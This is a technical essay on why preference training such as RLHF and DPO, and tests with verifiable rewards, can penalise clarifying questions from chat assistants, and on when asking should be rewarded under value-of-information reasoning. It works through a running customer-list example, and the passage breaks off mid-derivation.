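# Clarifying questions in preference training: why they are penalised and when asking should be rewarded

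## How preference training scores a reply

A clarifying question is one that an assistant asks to learn what the user wants before it answers or acts. Developers of chat assistants influence when the assistant asks one partly through preference training, in which people compare replies and training makes the language model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the language model to produce replies that a model of human preferences scores highly. A clarifying question can make the next answer much better but gives the user nothing immediately, so a score based on that reply alone may rank it below a confident guess.

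Suppose, as a running example, that a user uploads a customer list and writes "remove the duplicates". Some users who write this want to remove only repeated rows that match in every column, while others want one row per customer, even where the rows differ. The request is under-specified, meaning it leaves open something the right answer depends on. The assistant can pick one reading and act on it (a direct answer), return both versions of the list and let the user choose (a hedged answer), or ask which the user wants.

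### From example replies to a reward model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces preference training to several older fields, including economics, philosophy and optimal control. Researchers first used it on simulated robots and Atari games, then on summarising text. Later work builds on OpenAI's version, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They trained GPT-3 on a wide mix of written requests to produce models called InstructGPT. Most of the requests came from customers who had tried earlier InstructGPT models.

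Training starts from a language model that can continue text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, had them write good replies to prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those replies. This step, supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts.

The contractors then compared the model's own replies. For each prompt, a labeler ranked between four and nine of them. A ranking of K replies gives K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons, and the dataset covered some 33,000 prompts. Each comparison is a single-turn label, meaning that the labeler chose between two replies without seeing how the conversation would continue. The label is also purely relative. As Lambert points out, the "chosen" reply only has to be better than the alternatives shown, and every reply in the set may be wrong.

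The labelers wrote only some of the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to infer what the user meant and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, and they acknowledge that a labeler's reading could differ from the user's. Moderately ambiguous requests would therefore tend to stay in the data along with the labeler's guess at what the user meant, while the most ambiguous ones would tend to be left out.

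The comparisons serve to fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a reply and outputs one number. The link between that number and the labelers' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, including any earlier conversation, and *y*₁ and *y*₂ are two candidate replies. The left-hand side is the probability that a labeler prefers the first reply to the second. The reward *r*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's score for reply *y*. The logistic function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), where *e* is the base of the natural logarithm, turns the difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 for the first reply gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about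 95%. Adding 10 to every reward would not change any prediction, because only the difference matters.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the choices that labelers made come out as likely as possible. In practice, training minimises the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all the pairs, where *y*<sub>w</sub> is the preferred reply and *y*<sub>l</sub> the rejected one. The fit is loose. In a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training data 72.4% of the time and those of other labelers 69.6% of the time. The labelers agreed with each other at about the same rate, 72.6%, so much of the error probably comes from disagreement among people.

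In *Lecture 8* of the course that accompanies his book, Lambert objects that a single number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, and that people's preferences shift with framing and over time. That is a fair complaint about any use of the formula, but a narrower point matters more for clarifying questions. The formula includes the conversation so far and the reply, and has no term for what the user writes next. A labeler can try to imagine how the conversation would continue, and some of that guess will affect *r*, but the data don't include the continuation itself.

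### Optimising the model against the reward

In the third step the model writes replies to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Written out, training looks for the policy π, the rule that gives each possible reply its probability, that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

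The first term is the average reward over prompts *x* from a dataset *D* and replies *y* from the model. The second is a penalty for moving away from π<sub>ref</sub>, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. Without the penalty, the model could start producing odd text that the reward model overrates because nobody has compared replies of that kind. If the model almost never asked questions before this step, the penalty also discourages it from starting, so it needs a correspondingly clear reward for asking.

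Preference training spread because of its results. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred replies from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the known solution of the problem above, in which the best policy gives each reply its old probability multiplied by *e*^(*r*/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Turned around, the equation expresses the reward through the policy: *r*(*x*, *y*) equals β log(π(*y*|*x*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss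 that a developer can compute directly from the preference pairs:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates coming from pairs the model currently ranks the wrong way round. DPO is much simpler to run than the full RLHF pipeline, but it learns from the same preference pairs, so it can't capture anything the labels leave out either.

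Current recipes go well beyond these three steps. Lambert describes pipelines that add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and that train several specialist models before merging their skills into one. He also notes that the developers of the most complex models have not released full details of their training, so outsiders cannot tell from the published recipes how much the leading assistants of 2026 still depend on single-turn labels.

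### One reply or a whole conversation

InstructGPT's training treats each reply as a complete decision. The system draws a prompt, the model replies, the reward model scores the reply, and the episode ends. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this a contextual bandit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action changes the situation in which the learner acts next, but in standard RLHF, as Lambert explains, the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the model has just written. A model that asks which duplicates the user means therefore gets no answer.

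Training on longer conversations does not by itself change this, because the usual method treats all the earlier turns as one long prompt and trains only the last reply. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds that the earlier turns in such data come from another model. The trained model therefore learns to finish conversations it would not have started, and its performance can drop when it has to continue from its own earlier turns. Labelling practice also loses information. According to Lambert, developers normally collect a preference only at the final prompt of a conversation. Where they collect one at every turn, the conversation usually continues from the chosen reply, so a question the labeler rejects is never answered.

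The alternative is to treat the conversation as a sequence of decisions. In Gao and colleagues' formulation, the state is the transcript up to and including the user's latest message, and the action is the model's whole reply. The user's next message then moves the conversation to a new state. This step is random because different people can respond differently to the same reply. The reward comes at the end, for the whole conversation. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, use the same structure but collect preferences between two complete conversations. In their notation, ordinary RLHF is the special case in which the number of turns, *H*, equals 1.

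Training of this kind needs someone to write the user's side of the conversation. A rollout is one complete conversation sampled from the model during training, and a training run needs far more of these than people could take part in. Researchers therefore often use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user, usually with a hidden goal that the assistant has to discover or satisfy. Gao and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B-it, an open model from Meta. With text, unlike with a robot, a developer can return to any point in a conversation by feeding in the transcript again, and can then sample several continuations from that point. All results that rely on simulated users are uncertain because it is unclear how closely those users resemble real ones.

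### Figures for the running example

We need numbers to compare asking with answering for the request to remove duplicates. The values below are illustrative, chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy to follow and not taken from any experiment.

| Quantity | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Users who mean rows that match in every column | 60% |
| Users who want one row per customer | 40% |
| Chance of a correct result once the model knows which reading is meant | 90% |
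| Users who reply to a clarifying question | 90% |
| Worth of a correct result | 1 |
| Cost of an extra turn | 0.1 |

The remaining 10% of users leave without a result when the model asks a question. A wrong result is worth 0. The penalty for the extra turn applies whenever the model asks, whether or not the user replies.

### The vocabulary of later turns

Five terms recur whenever rewards cover more than the current reply. They can all be defined using one conversation about the customer list, in which the model takes three turns. In the first turn, the model asks which duplicates the user means, and the user says they want one row per customer. In the second, it returns the shortened list but garbles the accented letters in the names, and the user complains. In the third, it returns a correct list. Using the figures above, the question and the garbled list each receive a reward of −0.1,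 because each requires an extra turn from the user, and the correct list receives 1.

The **return** from a given turn is the total reward from that turn onwards, minus any penalties. If the first two turns each carry a penalty of 0.1 and the third earns a reward of 1, the return from the first turn is −0.1 − 0.1 + 1 = 0.8. The return from the third turn is 1, because it excludes the earlier penalties.

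The **reward horizon** is the number of later turns that count towards the reward of the present reply. With a horizon of zero, the question in the first turn scores −0.1. With a horizon of one, it scores −0.2. A horizon of two includes the correct list, which raises the score to 0.8. Technical papers often use "horizon" for the total number of turns, so the *H* = 1 of Lang and colleagues corresponds to a reward horizon of zero here.

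A **discount factor**, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a course on reinforcement learning, multiplies a reward that comes *k* steps later by γ to the power *k*. With γ = 0.9, the return from the first turn becomes −0.1 − 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.81 × 1 = 0.62. With γ = 0.5, it falls to 0.1. Standard RLHF sets γ to 1, so every word within a reply shares fully in the score. This has no effect on later turns, because the episode contains none. The running example already penalises delay by penalising each turn, so its γ stays at 1 unless a later section varies it.

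The **advantage** of a reply is how much better it is than the model's average reply at the same point, measured by return. It is written *A*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*), where *Q* is the expected return after taking action *a* (here, giving a particular reply) in state *s*, and *V* is the expected return from that state over the model's usual mix of replies. Training has to estimate both from samples. Suppose four rollouts start from the same request. One is the conversation above, with a return of 0.8, and the other three are direct answers. One direct answer happens to fit what the user meant and returns 1, while the other two return 0. The average return is 0.45, so the question has an estimated advantage of 0.35 and the lucky direct answer has 0.55. Training would then encourage the guess more strongly than the question, although the three guesses averaged only a third of a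 point. Four rollouts are too few, and more would bring the estimates closer to the true expectations.

**Credit assignment** means working out which turn of a conversation deserves the credit or blame for its outcome. Marvin Minsky described the problem in 1961. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) defines it as learning, from limited experience, how much an action influences an outcome, and names separating luck from informed decisions as a central difficulty. In the conversation about the customer list, the third reply receives the whole reward of 1 although it only repaired some accented letters, while the question that settled which rows to delete receives −0.1.

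## Where the penalty on asking enters

Training can favour direct answers over clarifying questions long before it divides credit among turns. The example replies may contain few questions, labelers may rank a question below a confident guess, and the reward model can then add its own biases. Many coding and mathematics tasks replace the labeler with an automatic test and have no user to reply. The evidence is much stronger for some of these points than for others, and much of it concerns related behaviour, such as admitting doubt, rather than asking questions.

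### Example replies with few questions

During supervised fine-tuning, the model also learns from the example replies how often to ask questions. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) reports that the assistant asked a question in 11.83% of samples from UltraChat, a set of conversations that developers use for this step. That figure covers every kind of question, so clarifying questions make up only part of it. Many requests need no question, so a low rate is harmful only when the examples pair under-specified requests with direct answers.

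Tülu 3 shows signs of harm at supervised fine-tuning, before preference training began. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared the copies of the model that its developers released after each training step. It measured abstention, meaning any reply that holds back a definite answer, whether by asking, adding caveats or saying "I don't know". On problems whose context lacked a necessary detail, abstention dropped sharply after supervised fine-tuning. On most other kinds of unanswerable question, both supervised fine-tuning and DPO improved abstention.

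Shaikh and colleagues got a different result with Mistral 7B, a small open model. They saved ten copies while fine-tuning it on UltraChat and compared each copy's questions and acknowledgements with those of people in the same conversations. More fine-tuning made the match neither better nor worse. So example data can suppress asking, but it doesn't always. The two teams also measured different things.

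A low starting rate of asking also makes it hard for the model to learn to ask later. Reinforcement learning can only encourage replies that the model produces during training. If the model asks in one reply out of 1,000, then about 94% of the time, none of 64 sampled replies to the same request will contain a question. In those cases, the model learns nothing about asking from that request, however large the reward for asking is.

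### What the labeler compares

Suppose the direct answer in the running example removes only the rows that match in every column. Sixty percent of users want this, and the model does it correctly 90% of the time, so a score for the reply alone averages 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The question delivers no list, so it scores at most 0, or −0.1 with the penalty for the extra turn. If scores of 0.54 and 0 went into the Bradley-Terry formula unchanged, labelers would choose the direct answer about 63% of the time.

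The gap widens if the labeler reads the answer before deciding what the request meant. An answer that removes matching rows makes removal seem like the natural reading of the request, and a labeler who adopts that reading will score the answer at 0.9. A labeler who keeps the other reading will score the same answer at 0, but even then the clarifying question can at best tie with it.

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, put the problem formally. They write θ for the user's goal, *q* for the request, *a* for a reply from the assistant and *o* for a later message from the user. The utility 𝒰 is how well the conversation serves the goal, after allowing for the user's effort. The best policy for a whole conversation is

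$$\pi^{*} \approx \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\{\theta,q\}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\,\mathcal{U}(\theta, q, [a,o]^{*}, a)\,\big]$$

where [*a*, *o*]* stands for any number of exchanges before the final reply. Their version of the RLHF objective is

$$\pi^{\mathrm{RLHF}} \approx \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\{\theta,q\} \sim \mathrm{lab}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\,\mathcal{U}(\theta, q, a)\,\big]$$

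The two lines differ in two places, and both differences are defects. First, the subscript "lab" means that the goals come from labelers' guesses about users, which can be wrong. Herlihy and colleagues add that labelers may also have different preferences from users, such as for longer replies. Second, the exchanges no longer appear inside the brackets. Utility now depends on one reply, so training favours replies that are useful immediately. Herlihy and colleagues also expect labelers to see few conversations in which a question turns out to help.

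The two defects interact in the running example. Over a whole conversation, asking is worth 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.71, because 90% of users reply, the model then succeeds 90% of the time, and the extra turn subtracts 0.1.

| How the labeler scores the replies | Question | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reply alone, sure that the user means matching rows | 0 at most | 0.90 |
| Reply alone, with the true 60/40 split in mind | 0 at most | 0.54 |
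| Whole conversation, sure that the user means matching rows | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Whole conversation, with the true 60/40 split in mind | 0.71 | 0.54 |

The question gets the higher score only in the last row. A labeler who feels sure of the user's meaning expects nothing useful from the user's reply, so the question still scores lower even when the score covers the whole conversation. Developers therefore have to correct both how labelers picture users and how much of the conversation the score covers.

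How much this matters in practice depends on how many requests are under-specified. Herlihy and colleagues sampled 600 English requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations with chatbots, and classed more than 23% as severely under-specified, meaning that they leave out something important and are difficult to answer well without it. They used a language model to classify the requests and checked it on synthetic ones, but left validation by people as a next step. Sampling error on 600 requests is about 3.4 percentage points either way, and the error from the classifier's mistakes could easily be larger. Such requests are plausibly common, but I would not base a training budget on this figure.

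### A film recommendation in two steps

The same researchers sorted chatbot replies into direct answers, hedged answers, clarifying replies that ask up to three questions, interrogating replies that ask more, refusals, empty replies and a miscellaneous class. With its default instructions, GPT-4 mostly answered directly at every level of under-specification, on both real and synthetic requests.

To measure the harm from this, they created synthetic requests for film recommendations. Each simulated user had up to four requirements, and the opening request revealed only some of them. If GPT-4 recommended films immediately, the conversation ended. If GPT-4 asked questions instead, the simulated user disclosed a requirement only when a question called for it, and GPT-4 then made its recommendations. A film's utility was the share of the user's requirements it met, and they averaged this over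 all the films GPT-4 suggested.

Clarifying earned nothing at the first step because it offered no film. It did much better at the second step, and improved most when the request had revealed one requirement or none. Hedging earned something at the first step, though less than a direct response. Clarifying replies were also the shortest on average at every level of under-specification. Herlihy and colleagues used length as a proxy for the effort of reading a reply.

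The set-up favours asking in some respects. The simulated user always replied, told the truth and lost nothing by waiting, whereas in the running example a tenth of users leave. Scoring a hedge by the average of its suggestions also penalises one that includes a perfect film among several bad ones, although a real user could pick the good one. Even so, the experiment shows that a score taken at the first step can rank replies in the wrong order. It can't show where GPT-4's habits came from, because nobody retrained the model, and Herlihy and colleagues call the link to RLHF a conjecture.

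### Questions before and after preference optimisation

Testing the conjecture requires comparing the same model before and after preference training, and Shaikh and colleagues come closest to doing this. They study grounding acts, which speakers use to check that they understand each other. The acts they count are clarifying questions, follow-up questions that seek more about something already understood, and acknowledgements such as "I see". They took 100 conversations each from emotional support, English teaching and charity fundraising, and had GPT-3.5 write a replacement for each of the expert's turns, given the same preceding text. GPT-3.5's turns were on average 77.5% less likely than the human expert's to contain a grounding act. In the emotional-support conversations, people asked for clarification in 3.05% of turns and GPT-3.5 never did.

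OpenAI had not published enough about GPT-3.5's training to explain the gap, so the researchers trained Mistral 7B themselves, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. The longer they ran DPO, the less the model's grounding acts coincided with the places where people used them. For clarifying questions, the correlation between training steps and this agreement was −0.78. Clarifying questions made up 0.47% of turns before DPO and 0.93% after, but the error margins are too wide to show that the rate changed.

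They also tested Archangel, a family of models trained on feedback from people, which makes it a better guide to ordinary RLHF. Grounding acts became 7.0% rarer on average after proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm widely used in RLHF, and 12.1% rarer after DPO. Those averages cover all grounding acts, so much of the decline could come from fewer acknowledgements, such as "I see", rather than fewer clarifying questions.

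The preference data for the Mistral experiment came from UltraFeedback. Shaikh and colleagues found a question in 13.77% of its preferred replies and 18.35% of its dispreferred ones, so questions were a quarter less common in preferred replies. With a dataset of that size, chance is a very unlikely explanation. But UltraFeedback is synthetic, so the judgements came from a language model rather than people. The count also includes every kind of question, so a reply that ends by offering more help counts the same as one that asks which duplicates to remove. It doesn't separate requests that needed a question from those that didn't, and even a good judge would mark down needless questions. The imbalance shows that training on UltraFeedback gives a model some incentive to ask less, but it is unknown whether people judging the same replies would have produced the same imbalance.

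### Reward models and expressions of doubt

A reward model has to score replies that no labeler compared. If the comparisons include few clarifying questions, the model's score for a clarifying question will depend largely on features the question shares with other replies. Expressed doubt is likely to be one of those features. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five open reward models: three from the Skywork family, one from the Allen Institute for AI and an older one from OpenAssistant. They added the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before right and wrong answers to questions on mathematics, common sense and general knowledge.

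An accurate reward model should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hesitant correct one, then a hesitant wrong one, and a confident wrong answer last. All five models reversed the last two, scoring confident wrong answers above hesitant wrong ones. When the correct answer was worded hesitantly, their accuracy in picking it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by removing a single direction from each model's internal representation of the text, which suggests that the models were responding in large part to the wording.

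These experiments didn't test clarifying questions. They tested doubt about facts the model could have known, while a clarifying question concerns something only the user knows, and a reward model might treat the two differently. Still, a model that asks which duplicates to remove is also withholding a confident answer, so a developer whose model has stopped asking should test the reward model directly on pairs of responses, one that asks a clarifying question and one that answers confidently.

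A reward model's length bias could instead favour asking. The older OpenAssistant model gave higher scores to long answers, but several of the newer ones penalised them, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the original bias. Under a reward model that penalises length, returning both versions of the customer list with explanations could lower the score more than asking a one-line question.

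### Automatic tests with no user to reply

In training on verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, and there may be no labeler. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training an open language model, describes a typical arrangement for coding agents. The model makes tens to hundreds of tool calls to work on a software task. When it stops, the system runs the task's tests and awards 1.0 if they all pass and 0.0 otherwise. There is no reward for intermediate steps and none from a model acting as judge. Some of the tasks come from past repairs to public code, with tests that fail until the repair is in place. A model that stops to ask a question leaves the code unchanged, so the tests fail and it receives 0.0.

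For the customer list, a test of this kind would give the question 0 and the direct answer 0.54 on average, the same scores they would get if only the reply were scored. Unlike a test script, a human labeler might imagine what the user would say next.

The harm from giving questions zero reward depends on the tasks. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) keeps a software task only if it has a complete description of the problem and a working hidden test, which left 11,218 of the original 59,136 tasks. If the description is complete, asking wastes time and should earn nothing. But the model trains only on tasks of this sort, so it has no chance to learn that some requests lack a necessary detail. It may then proceed without asking in conversations where the user could have supplied that detail.

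In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small Qwen and Llama models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Correct answers earned 1 and everything else earned 0, including "I don't know", even though the instructions offered that reply. They then tested the models on problems with a crucial fact removed or made ambiguous. All four models declined to answer less often than before training, with drops that sometimes exceeded 80%. In one test of unanswerable word problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct declined none after training.

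The researchers repeated the training with one change, replacing 10% of the problems with unanswerable versions for which only "I don't know" earned the reward. The same Llama model now declined 79% of those word problems, and its accuracy on five sets of answerable problems changed by between −4 and +2 percentage points. One of the Qwen models declined only 4%. Because Shi and colleagues changed the training problems and their rewards but kept the models the same, this is good evidence that the change in training caused the difference. The experiment tested declining rather than asking, but a clarifying question would also have earned zero in the original set-up.

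Other comparisons gave similar results. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the training stage with verifiable rewards lowered abstention in Tülu 3. They also found that abstention was on average 24% lower in two models fine-tuned for reasoning than in their ordinary counterparts. The reasoning models sometimes expressed uncertainty in their working but still gave a definite answer. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly reports that models identify the missing information but carry on reasoning, unlike the people in its experiment. Rewarding models for identifying what was missing improved abstention in four model families.

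Developers can also reward the question itself. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses a language model to grade each clarifying question on relevance, clarity and specificity, among other qualities, and adds the grade to the reward. Asking then no longer automatically scores zero, but a well-made question earns a reward whether or not the user's reply improves the result.

### Why rare questions do not identify the cause

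Assistants seldom ask clarifying questions, but that alone does not show that RLHF taught them not to. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) lean towards RLHF as the explanation. They tested ten models, all older than the leading models of 2026: six from OpenAI between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, two versions of Claude 3.5 and two of Qwen2.5. They used 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as who played a character that several actresses have played.

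When asked to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones, often 60–80% of the time, but they almost always gave an answer when asked for one. Even the model that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions, and adding relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer.

The gap is real, but it arises partly because the prompt included an instruction to answer. The recognition scores also overstate the models' ability to recognise ambiguity, because most models called many unambiguous questions ambiguous too. GPT-4 erred the other way, recognising only 15–27% of the ambiguous questions. Su and Cardie suggest that models learn to hide their awareness of ambiguity because training doesn't reward it, but this is untested because they did not compare any model before and after training.

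How often post-trained models ask also varies too much for one general cause to explain. *Generation Space Size* (2025) gave several models 871 prompts and collected ten replies to each. Qwen3-8B asked for more information at least once on 382 prompts and Llama-8B-Instruct on only 124, though both are chat models of about the same size. Their developers' choices of examples, labels and tasks could all contribute to this threefold difference, and a low rate in a finished model doesn't show which choice was responsible. Someone auditing a model needs copies from each stage of training, as with Tülu 3.

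### Labelers who look ahead

The best argument that the penalty is not built in is that labelers can consider what happens after a response, and developers can instruct them to do so. If labelers rank a useful question above a guess, the Bradley-Terry formula allows a reward model to learn that preference.

A general instruction to reward helpfulness does not settle how to rate a clarifying question, because a labeler could take "helpful" to mean producing a list now or getting the user the right list in the end. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, and reversed that priority for the final evaluations. Their instructions also changed during the project, so labels from different months may reflect different standards.

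Two models of preference make the disagreement precise. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, start from the usual assumption, which they call the partial-return model. It says that people compare two stretches of behaviour, τ₁ and τ₂, by adding up the rewards inside each:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{t \in \tau_1} r_t - \sum_{t \in \tau_2} r_t\Big)$$

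One example uses two short clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is speeding towards the wall but has not hit it yet. In the second, it escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape has lowered the reward so far, so the first clip has the higher partial return, although most people would choose the second.

Under the regret model, people instead judge how far each choice fell short of the best one available:

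$$\text{regret}(\tau) = \sum_{t \in \tau}\big[V^{*}(s_t) - Q^{*}(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_{t \in \tau} A^{*}(s_t,a_t)$$

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\text{regret}(\tau_2) - \text{regret}(\tau_1)\big)$$

The asterisk means that every later choice is the best possible, so *A*\* measures the advantage against the best possible reply rather than the model's average reply. In the running example, the best first reply is to ask, which is worth 0.71. Asking therefore has a regret of 0, and the direct answer has a regret of 0.71 − 0.54 = 0.17. Labelers now choose the question over the direct answer about 54% of the time.

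*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2024) applies this to chat models. If labels follow regret, the model developers call a reward model actually estimates *A*\*, which already includes the value of later turns. Choosing the highest-scoring reply is then the right policy for the whole conversation, even though training treats each turn as a separate task. On this account, standard RLHF would reward a good question with no change to the algorithm, and the UltraFeedback figures could mean that most of the questions in that dataset were bad.

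The main question is whether labelers do behave this way. In the 2022 experiment, regret predicted people's choices better than partial return did, but the choices were about movement around a small grid. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes people can tell good decisions from bad ones, which is harder for people with less expertise. For the customer list, the labeler would need to know what share of users intend each meaning, how many would reply to a question, and what the model would do with the answer. Misjudging that share is the defect Herlihy and colleagues describe in labelers' guesses.

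Assuming perfect play is also generous. Suppose the model asks, then removes matching rows whatever the user replies. Asking is now worth 0.9 × 0.54 − 0.1, or about 0.39, which is less than answering at once. A label based on *A*\* would still favour the question, because *A*\* assumes the model uses the reply perfectly.

Real data probably mix both kinds of judgement. Suppose some labelers score only the reply, giving the question 0 and the answer 0.54, and the rest judge by regret. With the figures above, about three quarters of the comparisons would have to come from labelers who judge by regret for the question to be chosen as often as the answer. If all labelers chose more consistently, that share would fall towards a half. Knox and colleagues suspect that training and the design of the labelling task can push people towards either way of judging, which would give the developer some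 control over the mix.

I think the evidence shows that preference training *can* penalise asking. The arithmetic implies this whenever the score ignores the user's reply, and the mathematics experiment shows a reward of this kind suppressing a closely related behaviour. There is much less evidence that human labels *usually* penalise a useful clarifying question. The results from models trained on human feedback mix clarifying questions with other grounding acts, and the imbalance in UltraFeedback comes from a model's judgements. A direct test would have people compare a useful question with a direct answer, once without the user's reply and once with it.

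## When a question deserves reward

A score that covers the user's reply must still separate useful questions from ones that waste the user's time. A question deserves reward when the expected result after the reply, minus the burden of asking, is better than the best result the assistant could expect without asking. The comparison must use the best alternative because the assistant may do better than a bare guess by returning both versions of the customer list, stating an assumption or checking a file.

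### The value of information

The rule comes from decision theory, where the value of information is the expected gain in the final result from learning something before deciding. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language-model agents. Let θ be what the user wants, *b*(θ) the probability the assistant gives to each possibility, and *U*(θ, *a*) the worth of action *a* to a user who wants θ. An assistant that acts at once can do no better than the action with the highest average worth:

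$$V(b) = \max_{a} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, U(\theta, a)$$

If it first asks a question *q*, each possible reply *y* changes its probabilities to *b*<sub>y</sub>, and it can choose an action to suit. The value of the question is the average improvement:

$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) - V(b)$$

The assistant should ask a question *q* when its value of information, VoI(*q*), is greater than the burden of asking. All of that value comes from being able to act differently depending on the reply, so a question has none if every reply would lead to the same action, however interesting the reply.

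The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the gain from learning exactly what the user wants, at no cost:

$$\mathrm{EVPI} = \sum_{\theta} b(\theta) \max_{a} U(\theta, a) - \max_{a} \sum_{\theta} b(\theta)\, U(\theta, a)$$

For the customer list, knowing which duplicates the user means would raise the average result from 0.54 to 0.9, so the EVPI is 0.36. Asking gains less than this because a tenth of users leave, which lowers the average by 0.09, and the extra turn lowers it by another 0.1. The average result from asking is therefore 0.71, which is 0.17 higher than from answering directly.

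These are averages over users, taken before anyone replies. Most users who reply will say they meant matching rows, and in those conversations a direct answer would have saved a turn. Asking was still the better choice, so a trainer who judges the question by one conversation will often mark it down unfairly.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, restate the well-known point that, before any deduction for asking and with correct updating, learning a reply never lowers the expected result, since the assistant could always ignore it. The proof assumes that a question changes only what the assistant knows, so the guarantee can fail when a user leaves, because the assistant also loses the chance to act. An agent that can carry on alone avoids this loss. If it asks, waits, and follows the likelier reading when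 no reply comes, asking is worth 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.54 − 0.1, or about 0.76.

Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, made early use of EVPI to rank clarifying questions. They collected 77,097 posts from three technical help forums, each with a question that a reader asked and the poster's answer. For a new post, their system took candidate questions from ten similar posts and scored each one:

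$$\mathrm{EVPI}(q \mid p) = \sum_{a} P(a \mid p, q)\, U(p + a)$$

Here *p* is the post, *a* is a possible answer, and *U* measures how complete the post would be with that answer added. If someone needs help with environment variables on Ubuntu, "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" scores well. Asking the make of their wifi card wouldn't help, and asking whether they run one exact kernel version would probably get an uninformative "no".

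Despite its name, this score doesn't subtract the value of responding to the post as it stands, and it includes no penalty for asking. It can rank questions but can't show whether any of them is worth asking. The estimate of *U* also came from a network trained to distinguish a post's real question and answer from ones borrowed from other posts, so it doesn't directly measure whether anyone solved the problem.

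In Rao and Daumé's test, two experts judged questions for each of 500 posts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was only 0.15 on the single best question but 0.58 on which questions were acceptable. A reward for resembling one reference question would therefore penalise many good ones.

### Changing one figure at a time

Let *p* be the share of users who hold the likelier reading, *w* the share who reply to a question, *m* the model's chance of success once it knows the reading, and *c* the cost of the extra turn. Asking is worth *mw* − *c* and a direct answer is worth *mp*, so asking wins when

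$$m(w - p) > c$$

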